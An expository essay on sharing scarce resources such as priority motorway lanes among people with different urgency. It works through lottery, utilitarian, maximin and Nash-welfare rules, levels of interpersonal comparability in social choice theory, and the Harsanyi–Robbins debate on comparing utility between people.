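# Comparing urgency between people when a scarce resource is shared

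## Sharing a scarce resource among people in different degrees of hurry

When a shared resource, such as a motorway lane or a well, cannot serve everyone who wants it at once, some rule has to settle who goes first. The simplest rules, such as a queue, a rota, a lottery or an equal ration, are easy to check, but they ignore that the resource matters more to some people than to others, and more to the same person on some days than on others. A rule that favours whoever needs the resource most would fix this, but someone would have to know how urgent each person's need is and how it compares with other people's. The comparison is harder, and economists and philosophers, who call it the problem of interpersonal comparability, still disagree about how far such comparisons make sense.

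Road lanes are a convenient example because largely the same people face the problem every morning. On Interstate 405, outside Seattle, drivers can pay a toll for a faster trip between Lynnwood and Bellevue. According to the Washington State transport department's guide for drivers, *I-405 Express Toll Lanes*, the rate adjusts to keep traffic moving, and motorcycles and qualifying carpools go free. In a simpler version without tolls, a controller keeps the priority lanes flowing by limiting how many cars may enter, while the other lanes are open to all and may clog. *Capacity* is the share of users who can get a place on one day. If 20 of every 100 cars fit into the priority lanes, capacity is 20 per cent.

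The controller might fill those places by toll, by lot, or by judging who is in the greatest hurry. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) points out that letting in cars at random relieves congestion as well as any other method, so long as the priority lanes are full. But the method affects which drivers benefit, and whether they benefit on a day when they need it.

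### Urgency and the urgency process

*Urgency* measures how much a person gains from getting the resource now, as a number that multiplies the resource's value. If a priority lane saves each driver ten minutes, a driver with urgency 1 gains 10 units and a driver with urgency 3 gains 30. A person's urgency can change from day to day. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller whose urgency is 1 on an ordinary day and on the day before her flight, but 10 on the day she has to reach the airport in the rush hour.

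Payments on a real priority lane suggest that urgency does shift in this way. *The Value of Urgency* (Bento, Roth and Waxman, 2020) uses 433,623 weekday morning trips from 2013 to study express lanes on the I-10 freeway into Los Angeles. The average toll was $3.73 and the average saving 4.3 minutes. In the tenth of trips with the smallest savings, the tolls would imply a wage of about $640 an hour, or $1.3 million a year, if drivers were paying only for the minutes saved. But drivers in that group used the lanes only 8.8 times a month on average, whereas people who valued every minute so highly would have used them nearly every morning, and the most common cars in the lanes were Honda Civics, Toyota Corollas and Toyota Camrys. Bento and his co-authors attribute 87 per cent of what drivers were willing to pay to a fixed value they placed on not being late that day, regardless of the minutes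 saved. This "value of urgency" is a sum of dollars, so it is narrower than the multiplier defined above. The data also cover only people who paid, so they don't show how many drivers were just as late and stayed in the slow lanes.

A person's *urgency process* is the pattern of urgency levels they have over time, including how often each occurs. *CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for managing a congested commuter road, describes commuters who are flexible on some days and must be punctual on others. In one of its cases, everyone has urgency 1 on four days in five and urgency 6 on the fifth, for an average of 2. Models of this kind usually take the process as given, so missing the priority lane on Monday does not raise anyone's urgency on Tuesday, although in reality a delay can leave more work for the next day.

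### One hundred users and twenty places

A case with 100 users and 20 places a day is small enough to work out by hand what each rule does. Fifty users, the *steady users*, have urgency 2 every day. The other fifty, the *often-late users*, each have an equal chance of urgency 3 or urgency 1 each day, independent of other users and other days. A user who gets a place gains that day's urgency, and the others gain nothing. No one has a prior claim to the lane, as an emergency caregiver might.

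Both groups have the same average urgency. For a steady user it is plainly 2, and for an often-late user it is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Over many days, what a user gets out of the lane depends on how often that user gets a place at each level of urgency. Write *a* for a steady user's chance of a place on any day, *b* for an often-late user's chance on a day with urgency 3, and *c* for the same user's chance on a day with urgency 1. The *long-run average gain*, the amount a user gains per day when good and bad days are averaged together, is then:

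- for a steady user, 2*a*
- for an often-late user, ½ × 3*b* + ½ × 1*c*, or 1.5*b* + 0.5*c*

On an average day, 50 steady users and 50 often-late users, 25 with urgency 3 and 25 with urgency 1, want the lane, so any rule has to keep 50*a* + 25*b* + 25*c* at or below 20. Any rule that treats the members of each group alike is a choice of the chances *a*, *b* and *c* within that limit.

An equal lottery sets all three chances to 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2. This is each user's *fair share*, the share of service a person would get from an equal lottery among all users. The steady user gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 a day. The often-late user gains 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 a day, and the hundred users together gain 40. The two groups gain the same amount per person because their average urgency is the same and their chance of service doesn't depend on urgency. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani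 and colleagues, 2024) used the same fact to set up an online experiment with 400 people. Some participants had urgency 1 or 5 with equal chances. Others had urgency 1 three times in four and urgency 9 one time in four. Both processes average 3, so random allocation offered every participant the same expected score. Average urgency therefore couldn't explain any difference in what the two groups achieved beyond that score.

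The lottery is equal, but it gives some places to people who benefit little from them. On an average day, five of the twenty places go to often-late users whose urgency happens to be 1, while twenty often-late users with urgency 3 get none.

Coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly, so the number of often-late users with urgency 3 might be 21 on one morning and 29 on another. The standard deviation around the average of 25 is about 3.5. Fixing the number at 25 is simpler, but with 100 real people it would be a rough approximation. With 100,000 people in the same proportions, 25,000 would have urgency 3, give or take a hundred or so, and the approximation would be very good. Elokda and colleagues rely on fluctuations being relatively small in large populations when they require that there be enough places on average instead of on each day. The hundred users are best read as percentages of a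 large population.

The *utilitarian rule* is to choose the allocation with the largest sum of gains. Each user who gets a place adds that day's urgency to the sum, so the rule serves the most urgent users first. Moving a place from one often-late user with urgency 1 to another with urgency 3 raises the sum by 2, and few people would object, because both have the same process and will change roles on some other morning. Moving a place from a steady user with urgency 2 to an often-late user with urgency 3 raises the sum by 1. These two users never change roles, so the case for the move rests entirely on the claim that a 3 in one person's life outweighs a 2 in another's.

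### Differences of scale and differences of pattern

Two people's urgency can differ in two ways, and each makes that claim doubtful for its own reason.

People's urgency numbers may differ in *scale*. For example, an often-late user might report 30 on bad days and 10 on good days, where the others report 3 and 1. Good and bad days are equally frequent for everyone, and a bad day is still three times as urgent as a good one, but this user's numbers are ten times as large. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether this user likes strong words, has more money to set against a lost hour, or has far more at stake on every trip. In *CARMA*, Elokda and colleagues interpret such a difference as one of income. They hold that the size of an urgency number is meaningful only among people of the same type, since each individual measures inconvenience on a personal scale, and they divide each person's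 urgency by that person's own average. The user's 30 and 10 then become 1.5 and 0.5, the same as everyone else's.

The division loses nothing if the larger numbers came from a habit of speech, but if this user really did have ten times as much riding on each trip, it discards that difference. One way to avoid this is to account for lasting claims to priority separately. In the 2025 article, each person has a weight for access rights, which is equal for most people and larger for some, such as emergency caregivers. The urgency numbers then only have to describe how one day differs from another.

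People may also differ in *pattern*, meaning that one is urgent more often than another, or that one person's urgency varies more. The steady and often-late users differ only in this way, because their averages are equal. Dividing by the average does not remove the difference. The steady user's 2 becomes a 1 every day, while the often-late user's 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, so the often-late user still has the higher number on half of all days. Even if everyone agreed on a common scale, it would still be unclear how the frequency of urgent days should affect a person's claim. One might think a day with urgency 3 is equally bad whoever has it, so a person with many such days should get the lane on many days. Or one might think that someone who is in a rush half the time has a weaker claim on each occasion than someone who rarely is. We can't settle this from the urgency process alone, because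 it contains only levels and frequencies, not reasons, so a nurse who is on call every other day and a clerk who oversleeps every other day can have identical processes.

An early form of the problem appears in the 2022 paper with the airport example. Elokda and colleagues considered pairs of people competing for a single place, and compared their own scheme with a controller who always gives the place to the more urgent person. In one case, half the population was highly urgent a tenth of the time and the other half was highly urgent half the time. The second group won 60 per cent of its contests and the first group 40 per cent. The groups differed in average urgency (1.9 against 5.5) as well as in pattern, so the result does not show which difference caused the gap.

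The question in its present form comes from a 2025 article by Elokda and colleagues, control engineers at ETH Zurich. They gave four groups of commuters the same average urgency but different patterns of urgency from day to day. In their simulated rush hour of 9,000 commuters, the utilitarian rule never admitted the group whose urgency was the same every day. They suggested that the patterns could represent how often a person is late for work, in which case the rule punishes people who always keep to their schedules. The label "often-late" follows that reading. It implies fault, which the nurse on call would resent, and it is unclear how much of the complaint against the rule would remain without that implication.

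Whether the complaint is right depends on how, if at all, one person's urgency can be compared with another's. Utilitarians put everyone's urgency on a common scale and add it up. Others measure urgency by *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up to get a place. A third group does not compare people, and measures each person's gains only against that person's own fallback, such as having no service. Some in this group would have users bid for places with karma, tokens that nobody can buy or sell and that the system redistributes after each round. A fourth group would use a public standard of need that anyone can check, instead of private feelings or payments. Each view depends on a different assumption about what a planner can know, and *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, matches such assumptions to the rules they permit.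 It also notes, in favour of public standards, that operators of regulated infrastructure must often base their decisions on objective, transparent and verifiable criteria. A person's own report of being in a hurry does not meet these criteria.

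## What can be compared between people, and which rule each answer permits

A controller who puts an often-late user's 3 ahead of a steady user's 2 assumes that both numbers are in the same units. Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to turn many people's interests into one decision, tests such assumptions by rewriting one person's numbers in different units, like turning miles into kilometres, and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, the rule depends on a comparison between people, and anyone who uses the rule needs grounds for that comparison. The question of whether people can be compared then becomes the more exact question of which rewritings of their numbers should leave the decision unchanged. A planner who claims to know little about how people compare has to accept many such rewritings, and few rules give the same decision under all of them.

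An *outcome* is a complete way of sharing the resource, such as an equal lottery that runs all year. Each person has a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes that are better for them. In the lane example, the number is the user's long-run average gain, which is 0.4 for everyone under the equal lottery. Urgency, meaning the gain from having a place, is a difference between two such numbers. A rule ranks the outcomes from best to worst using everyone's numbers.

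### From rankings to numbers

Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern subject, allowed his rules much less information than this. They use only each person's ranking of the outcomes. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he asked whether voting and markets, which combine many people's tastes, can be as consistent as one dictator's choices. Majority voting can be inconsistent. Suppose one commuter ranks a toll above a lottery above a queue, another ranks the lottery above the queue above the toll, and a third ranks the queue above the toll above the lottery. Two of the three prefer the toll to the lottery, two prefer the lottery to the queue, and two prefer the queue to the toll, so the votes go round in a circle and yield no ranking.

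Arrow proved that a rule for ranking three or more outcomes must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, if it produces a ranking whatever people's preferences are, follows every unanimous preference, and ranks each pair of outcomes using only people's preferences over that pair. Amartya Sen, in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, replaced people's preference rankings with numbers, so that a planner could add as much or as little comparison between people as seemed justified. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Sen with the now common reading of Arrow's result, that the planner had too little information.

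### Four conditions on a rule

Arrow's requirements also apply to numbers, with some additions. The *Pareto principle* ranks one outcome above another if everyone does better in it. Hall and colleagues show that common measures of inequality violate this principle. If two drivers lose 1 and 2 minutes under one plan and 3 minutes each under another, both are better off under the first. But a planner who minimises the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, would pick the second, because both drivers lose the same amount of time.

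*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's numbers in those two. Hall and colleagues illustrate a violation with a rule that divides each person's cost by the range of that person's costs over all the options, then adds the results. Suppose the costs to two drivers, in minutes, are 2 and 4 under plan X, 4 and 2 under plan Y, and 3 each under plan Z. Each driver's range is 2, so X and Y tie. If the forecast for Z changes to 1 and 8 minutes, the ranges become 3 and 6. The total for X falls to 4/3 and the total for Y to 5/3, so X wins although nothing about X or Y has changed. A planner who favoured X could get it by proposing a suitable Z that nobody intends to carry out.

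*Continuity* prevents tiny changes in the numbers from reversing a clear ranking. *Leximin*, which compares outcomes by their worst-off person and, if they tie, by the next worst-off, violates it. Between gains of (1, 5) and (1, 1), leximin favours the first. If both gains in the second outcome rise by a thousandth, leximin favours the second, although one person then gains almost 4 units less than in the first. Any real measurement of gains is out by more than a thousandth, so measurement error alone could reverse the ranking.

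*Anonymity* means that swapping people's numbers doesn't change the ranking. A gain of 3 for one driver and 1 for another counts the same as the reverse. Anonymity suits cases where nobody has a prior claim, and Hall and colleagues treat it as optional.

If a rule has to work for whatever numbers people turn out to have, then Pareto, independence and continuity together imply that one formula, applied only to those numbers, settles the whole ranking. This result goes back to work by Sen and to *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977). The nurse on call and the clerk who oversleeps have identical numbers, so no rule that meets these conditions can distinguish between them. Anyone who thinks the nurse's reason should count has to build it into the numbers or give up one of the conditions.

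### Four levels of comparability

The remaining step is to choose the formula, using the rewritings. Here *u* is a person's number, *s* is any positive scale and *t* is any shift, with a subscript *i* where each person may have a different one. Numbers are *ordinal* if only their order is meaningful, and *cardinal* if the relative size of their differences is too, as with temperatures.

| Level of comparability | Rewritings that must not change the decision | Comparisons between people that still mean something | Rule that follows |
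|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level comparability | any increasing function, the same for everyone | who is worse off than whom | judge an outcome by its worst-off person |
| Cardinal non-comparability | *sᵢ* × *u* + *tᵢ* | none | dictatorship, or the product of gains if there is a fixed benchmark |
| Cardinal unit comparability | *s* × *u* + *tᵢ* | who gains more | the sum |
| Cardinal full comparability | *s* × *u* + *t* | who gains more and who is worse off | the mean plus a term for inequality |

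**Ordinal level comparability** means that a planner can tell who is worse off but not by how much. Such a planner can't rank outcomes by total welfare, because the ranking can depend on which numbers represent the same order. Welfare levels of 9 and 1 have a higher total than 5 and 4 (10 against 9), but replacing every number with its square root, which leaves everyone in the same order, reverses the ranking (4 against about 4.24). With anonymity, the remaining rules pick a position in the order from worst off to best off and judge every outcome by the welfare of whoever occupies it. That position could be the worst-off, the median or the best-off. Choosing the worst-off requires an equity condition: moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, never makes an outcome worse. The result is the *maximin* rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls.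 D'Aspremont and Gevers reach leximin instead, because they do not require continuity but do require that people who are indifferent between the outcomes have no influence on the ranking.

Urgency does not affect priority at this level because it is a difference in welfare, and the planner cannot compare such differences between people. Priority goes to whoever is worst off overall, so a badly off driver in no hurry can go before a well-off driver who is very late.

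**Cardinal unit comparability** allows the planner to compare people's gains and losses, but not how well off they are to begin with. Given anonymity, the utilitarian rule is the only one permitted, as an argument adapted from d'Aspremont and Gevers's proof shows. Suppose one plan gives two people gains of (1, 5) and another gives them (3, 3). The planner may shift each person's numbers by the same amount in both plans. Subtracting 1 from the first person's numbers and 3 from the second person's turns the plans into (0, 2) and (2, 0). These differ only in who has which number, so by anonymity they rank equal, and so do the original plans. Repeating this procedure shows that any two plans with the same total rank equal. If the totals differ, the Pareto principle puts the larger one ahead. Without anonymity, the rule is a weighted sum, with weights that the planner has to justify.

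So the sum doesn't reflect how gains are spread because of the information the planner has allowed. To prefer (3, 3) to (1, 5), a planner must be able to compare levels, and so to say that the person with 1 is worse off than the person with 5. The economist John Harsanyi reached the sum differently, from how rational people choose under risk.

**Cardinal full comparability** permits comparisons of both levels and differences in well-being between people. The rule is then the mean well-being plus a term that depends on how far each person is above or below the mean, and that doubles when all those distances double. One version subtracts from the mean a fixed fraction of the gap between the mean and the worst-off person. A fraction of 0 gives the utilitarian rule, and a fraction of 1 gives maximin.

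Even this leaves out things that many people care about. Roberts supposes that gains of (10, 10) and (8, 14) rank equal. They do when the fraction is one third, because the mean of 8 and 14 is 11, the worst-off person is 3 below it, and subtracting a third of that gap from the mean gives 10. Roberts shows, by rescaling and shifting everyone's numbers together, that (10, 10) must then also rank equal with (9, 12) and (6, 18). A planner who accepts a loss of 2 to one person for a gain of 4 to another must therefore accept a loss of 4 for a gain of 8, and so on at the same ratio, however wide the gap between them becomes. The rule also can't take account of whether everyone is destitute or rich, because adding the same amount to everybody's number doesn't change the ranking.

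### No comparison, and one benchmark

Cardinal non-comparability matters most for the steady users' complaint. At this level, each person's numbers have their own scale and starting point. We can say that, for a particular driver, a lottery improves on a queue twice as much as a rota does, but not that one driver gains more than another.

Cardinal numbers that can't be compared between people carry more information than Arrow allowed, but on their own they don't help. Roberts explains that comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least three outcomes, and independence restricts the rule to two at a time. Suppose a driver's numbers are 7 for the toll and 4 for the lottery. Subtract 4 and divide by 3, and they become 1 and 0. Multiply by 1,000, and they become 1,000 and 0. Any pair of numbers in which the toll is ahead can be rescaled into any other such pair, so the only information left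 is that this driver prefers the toll. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove in general that, given independence, cardinal numbers without comparison are equivalent to plain rankings. The planner is therefore back in Arrow's position. As Sen showed in 1970, the only rules left are dictatorial, and adding anonymity removes those as well.

The way out is to weaken independence by one outcome. *Partial independence* allows the ranking of two outcomes to depend on people's numbers in those two and in one fixed *benchmark*, which is worse for everyone than the outcomes under comparison. For a road lane it might be no service at all. Write *u*(*x*), *u*(*y*) and *u*(*x₀*) for a person's numbers in outcomes *x* and *y* and in the benchmark. Now there is something to measure a gain against, and the ratio

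(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*x₀*)) ÷ (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*x₀*))

keeps its value under any rewriting. The shift cancels in each difference and the scale cancels in the division. Multiply everyone's ratios together and rank *x* above *y* if the result exceeds 1. That is the same as comparing the products of people's gains over the benchmark, which is Nash welfare. In the general form each gain has its own exponent, and anonymity makes the exponents equal.

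Unequal exponents are useful when people hold unequal rights. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, apply them to irrigation, where nobody can reliably compare what a litre of water is worth to farmers with different crops and soils. If each farmer's exponent is that farmer's water rights, and the benchmark is receiving no water, the product is largest when the water is divided in proportion to the rights. The value of a litre to each farmer doesn't affect this division, so nobody has to measure it.

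Under cardinal non-comparability, dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies both Pareto and full independence, and no rule does once anonymity is added. The product (Nash welfare) becomes possible when the rule may use one fixed benchmark. Hall and colleagues state this result exactly, but other papers on traffic control are less careful. Elokda and colleagues, in their 2025 article on karma, call cardinal non-comparability the weakest level at which a rule can satisfy both Pareto and independence, and they take this as support for Nash welfare. Read literally, this is wrong. Dictatorship already satisfies both conditions with Arrow's rankings, and Nash welfare violates full independence because it depends on the benchmark. Shilov and colleagues do require partial independence for the product, but they also write that no rule satisfies Pareto and full independence at this level, which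 is true only if dictatorship has already been excluded.

The karma article can be read more charitably. Shilov and colleagues also show that the product is compatible with full independence if everyone's gains are positive and measured from a fixed zero, so that only the scales are arbitrary. Long-run gains from a lane seem to meet these conditions, since no service is worth 0 to everyone. But someone still has to choose that zero, and the choice is built into the numbers before the rule is applied.

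Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) made early use of the benchmark in economics. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, they assume an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, and prove that the product is the only rule that meets their criteria. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, shows that the product is also the only rule whose ranking never changes when one person's scale changes, just as the sum is the only rule unaffected by each person's choice of zero. Weakening independence differently allows other rules that ignore scale. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, for example, derives a sum of gains in which everyone's best available outcome counts as 1.

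### A rescaling that changes the sum's choice

We can compare the sum and the product with an example in which a steady user and an often-late user compete for one place each day. Under plan A, the often-late user gets the place whenever their urgency is 3, which is half the days, and the steady user gets it on the other half. The steady user gains 2 × ½ = 1 a day and the often-late user gains 3 × ½ = 1.5. Under plan B, the often-late user gets the place on only half of those days, and the steady user gets it the rest of the time. The steady user then gains 2 × ¾ = 1.5 a day and the often-late user gains 3 × ¼ = 0.75.

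Now let the steady user's numbers double, so that the same person reports an urgency of 4 every day.

| | Steady user's gain | Often-late user's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Plan B | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| Plan A, steady user's numbers doubled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Plan B, steady user's numbers doubled | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

Plan A is better by the sum before the doubling, and plan B is better after it. Plan A is better by the product both times, because doubling one person's numbers doubles the product for every plan. Whether this counts in favour of the product depends on why the numbers doubled, and the same is true of dividing each person's urgency by its average.

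### Forty long commutes and forty short ones

Shilov and colleagues give a road example in which the choice of level changes who gets the better route. Forty long-distance commuters drive from an outer town through an inner town to the city, and forty short-distance commuters start from the inner town. From the inner town, everyone can take either a fast road or a slow road.

In an example with made-up numbers, the drive from the outer town to the inner one takes 15 minutes. From the inner town, drivers can take a slow road, which takes 20 minutes however many cars use it, or a fast road, which takes one minute for every four cars on it. Without control, all 80 drivers take the fast road, which then also takes 20 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch. A controller who limits the fast road to 40 cars cuts its time to 10 minutes. Drivers' total time beyond the inner town then falls from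 1,600 minutes to 1,200, the lowest possible. The controller must still decide which 40 drivers get the fast road.

If the planner can compare only people's gains and losses of time, the rule is to add them up, regardless of whose they are. Any 40 drivers therefore give the same total of 1,200 minutes. Shilov and colleagues associate this level of comparison with toll schemes that convert time into money without accounting for drivers' incomes.

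If the planner can also compare total delays, the rule may give extra weight to the worst-off. The long-distance commuters have already spent 15 minutes on the road, so they get the faster option. Their total journey then takes 25 minutes and the short-distance commuters' takes 20, whereas the opposite choice would make them 35 and 10. Shilov and colleagues justify comparing delays in this way by pointing out that everyone has 24 hours in a day.

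If the planner refuses to compare the two groups, the rule is to maximize the product of each driver's time saving relative to a benchmark, for which Shilov and colleagues use traffic without control. The first 15 minutes are the same with and without control, so they don't affect the saving. Each driver saves 10 minutes on a day on the fast road and nothing on a day on the slow one. If the long-distance commuters get the fast road on a share *p* of days, they save 10*p* minutes a day on average and the others save 10(1 − *p*). The product is largest when *p* is one half, so every driver uses each road half of the time.

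All three answers have the same total delay, so none is more efficient, and a preference for one has to come from a view about the people.

### Who decides what can be compared

One objection is that the choice of level is a moral or political decision, and that the theorems only make that decision harder to see. The commuter example supports this objection. Minutes of delay are easy to compare between people because a clock measures them. The reason Shilov and colleagues suggest for not comparing them is that long-distance commuters may have preferred a large house to a short drive. That is a judgement about which burdens people should bear themselves, and no measurement could confirm or refute it.

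In an example from Moulin, people in a shared room have to divide the radio's time among five stations, and each person likes exactly one. Maximizing the sum of their utilities gives all the time to the most popular station, the worst-off-first rule gives each station a fifth, and maximizing the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans. For music, Moulin finds the proportional answer the most sensible. But if the stations are instead five sinking boats and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks almost everyone would go to the fullest boat, which maximizes the sum. If each station carries news from a different home town, equal time seems right. Every version assigns 1 to the option a person wants and 0 to the rest, so what the planner knows about scales cannot explain why the best answer changes.

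The engineers concede much of this. Shilov and colleagues write that the level of comparability can be "a deliberate decision guided by politics, social agreements, and public sentiment". They add that their procedure also works in reverse, so a designer who wants a particular rule can find out which comparisons it needs and then collect that information. Hall and colleagues ask designers to publish the level they have assumed, together with the rule, the weights and any benchmark, as part of the system's specification. The operator of a power grid that has to cut back the output of rooftop solar panels might state that it adds up losses because every household has the same equipment and tariff. Publishing the judgement lets people argue with it but doesn't justify it, and Hall and colleagues mostly describe the choice as a matter of what the designer knows.

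Roberts distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from comparisons that are meaningful but unavailable. Two planners could both specify "cardinal non-comparability" today for these different reasons, which can lead to different policies later. A planner who lacks data on how urgent people's trips are should try to estimate that urgency, and may move to a richer level of comparability once the estimate is good enough. A planner who thinks that one person's hurry cannot be weighed against another's would ignore the same data however good they became.

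Declining to compare people is not neutral either. D'Aspremont and Gevers call the ban on comparisons "potentially quite dangerous" for equity because, together with the Pareto principle and independence, it leaves only dictatorship, which gives one person all the weight. Nash welfare avoids dictatorship but still weighs people against each other, since doubling one person's gain exactly makes up for halving another's, whatever the two gains were. The philosophical paper *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) grants that social choice can do without comparisons of welfare in the narrow sense, but argues that the old claim that social choice requires comparisons still holds up well if comparison is understood more broadly.

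If we ask the public how much a 3 in one life weighs against a 2 in another, people will disagree, and combining their comparisons is itself a social choice problem. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, finds that under mild conditions, if people's comparisons cover only levels and differences, the only way to combine them is to adopt one person's comparisons outright. A compromise is possible only if the comparisons are on a ratio scale, with a zero that means the same thing for everyone.

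## The utilitarian view: serve the most urgent first

The utilitarian rule requires a controller to compare people's gains, but not how well off they are to begin with. Suppose the urgency numbers in the lane example are correct and share one scale. On an average morning, 25 often-late users have urgency 3. They take all 20 places, so each has a 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 chance of getting one. An often-late user has urgency 3 on half of all mornings, and so gains ½ × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2 a day in the long run. A steady user, with urgency 2, always ranks below users with urgency 3 and gains nothing. The average over all hundred users is 0.6 a day, against 0.4 under the equal lottery.

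With exactly 100 people, fewer than 20 often-late users would have urgency 3 on about 6% of mornings. The spare places on those mornings would let each steady user into the lane about once every 400 days.

The larger total, 60 a day instead of 40, is the simplest argument for the rule, but only half of the increase depends on comparing people. Under the lottery each group has 10 places a day. If the often-late users kept their 10 places and used them only on urgent mornings, their total would rise from 20 to 30 and the steady users would still have their 20, so nobody would lose. The other 10 units come from giving the steady users' places to more often-late users with urgency 3. To count that as an improvement, a controller needs a reason to add one person's gains to another's and a scale for adding them.

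### Harsanyi's two arguments for adding

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the utilitarians Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took adding up people's welfare for granted, and compelling arguments for it came only with the economist John Harsanyi. He gave two, in articles published in 1953 and 1955, and both start from how people choose when they face risk.

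Suppose an often-late user finds a one-in-three chance of a place on an urgent morning as good as a certain place on an easy one. Then the urgent place is worth three times as much to that user. More generally, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Only the zero and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary.

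Harsanyi's first argument is a thought experiment in which an *impartial observer* has to choose a rule for the lane without knowing which of the hundred users he or she will be. The observer is equally likely to be any of them, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their commute. An observer who is consistent about risk picks the rule with the highest average. The lottery averages 0.4 a day. Serving the most urgent gives an even chance of 1.2 or nothing, which averages 0.6, so the observer chooses that rule.

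John Rawls used a similar device to reach a different conclusion. He thought that people choosing the terms of their whole lives should guard against the worst position instead of aiming for the best average outcome. Here, the worst position is that of a steady user who never gets a place. Such caution seems more reasonable when people are sharing drinking water than when the stake is ten minutes on a motorway.

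Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does not need the observer. He assumed that each user's choices under risk are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, that the controller's rankings of plans are too, and that the controller is indifferent between two plans whenever every user is. He proved that the controller must then rank plans by a weighted sum of the users' numbers.

A case with two users shows why. Plan X gives the first user a gain of 2 and the second nothing, plan Y does the reverse, and plan Z gives each of them 1. A fourth plan is to toss a coin once to choose between X and Y. Each user expects a gain of 1 from the toss, so each is indifferent between the toss and Z, and the controller must be indifferent too. But a controller who is consistent about risk values the toss at the midpoint between X and Y. If X and Y are equally good, because they differ only in who gets what, then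 the toss is as good as X, and so splitting the two units equally is no better than giving both to one person.

The sum also follows if the planner can compare people's gains and losses but cannot tell who is worse off, as with cardinal unit comparability. Harsanyi's result is stronger in one respect, because it rules out giving the worse-off person extra weight even when the controller knows exactly who that is.

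Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that a controller might reasonably prefer the coin toss to plan X, because the toss gives the second user a chance. The steady users could make the same argument for the lottery. Utilitarians usually answer that either way, one person gets the place and the other doesn't. They add that any resentment the second user feels at never having had a chance should be counted as a harm.

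A second objection matters more for the lane. Harsanyi's theorem fixes the form of the rule but leaves the weights open. Suppose a controller gives every steady user a weight of 1.6 and every often-late user a weight of 1. A steady user's 2 then counts as 3.2, and steady users go first every morning, yet the controller has broken none of Harsanyi's conditions. Requiring equal weights doesn't solve this, because equal weights mean something only if the numbers share a unit. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark made the related point that numbers describing how people gamble need not measure how well their lives go. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an economics dictionary entry, Harsanyi (2008) notes that Arrow and Rawls also thought attitudes to gambling morally irrelevant, and disagrees with them. If he is right, the numbers measure what matters within each life, but finding a shared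 unit still requires comparing lives.

### Whether anyone can make the comparison

Harsanyi argues that we can compare how much different people would benefit from something. His first example is a person with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wants to give it to a friend. One thing to consider is which friend would enjoy it most. Voters and officials make a similar comparison when they ask who would benefit most from public help. So do people in a station queue when they let through a stranger whose train is about to leave.

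Lionel Robbins, who taught economics in London, accepted that people judge whose need is more urgent, but argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that these judgments are not scientific. An economist can observe that a driver prefers the priority lane to the slow one and find out what she would give up for it, but no observation shows that her preference is stronger than another driver's. Introspection does not help either, since each of us can look only into our own mind.

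Robbins explained where this view came from in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted as Robbins (1997). He recalled a story about an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not think of a way to prove him wrong. The Brahmin is like a driver who sincerely reports an urgency of 20 where everyone else reports 2.

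Robbins did not call such comparisons meaningless, according to an article in Mises Wire, although people who reject them all often cite him as an ally. He described his own attitude to political questions as "provisional utilitarianism", and in most cases he found calculations that did not treat people as equal "morally revolting". In the comment, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". On this view, a controller can reasonably assume that the steady and the often-late users share one scale, but should present this as a moral assumption, not a measurement.

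Many economists after Robbins were stricter and recommended only changes that harm nobody. In the lane example, they could approve the step from 40 to 50, in which the often-late users save their own places for urgent mornings, but they could not judge the step from 50 to 60.

Harsanyi replies to Robbins that differences between people have causes, so someone's genes, upbringing and experience explain why an hour's delay distresses them more than it distresses a neighbour. If *R* lists all these characteristics and *A* describes a person's circumstances, a single function *V*(*A*, *R*) gives everybody's utility, because *R* already contains whatever makes people differ. Judging another driver's urgency then means estimating *V* for that driver's *R*. Harsanyi admits that we know little about *V* and will make significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but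 these errors don't make the judgements meaningless.

This is a good answer to anyone who calls the comparison meaningless, but a weaker answer to Robbins. If we take any version of *V* and double its values for every anxious person, the new version predicts exactly the same choices, because doubling one person's values never changes what that person prefers. So evidence about choices can't show which version is right, even though the version we use can affect whether an anxious driver should go first. We might use other evidence, such as faces, stress hormones or what people say, but we first have to decide that the same signs indicate the same amount of distress in different people.

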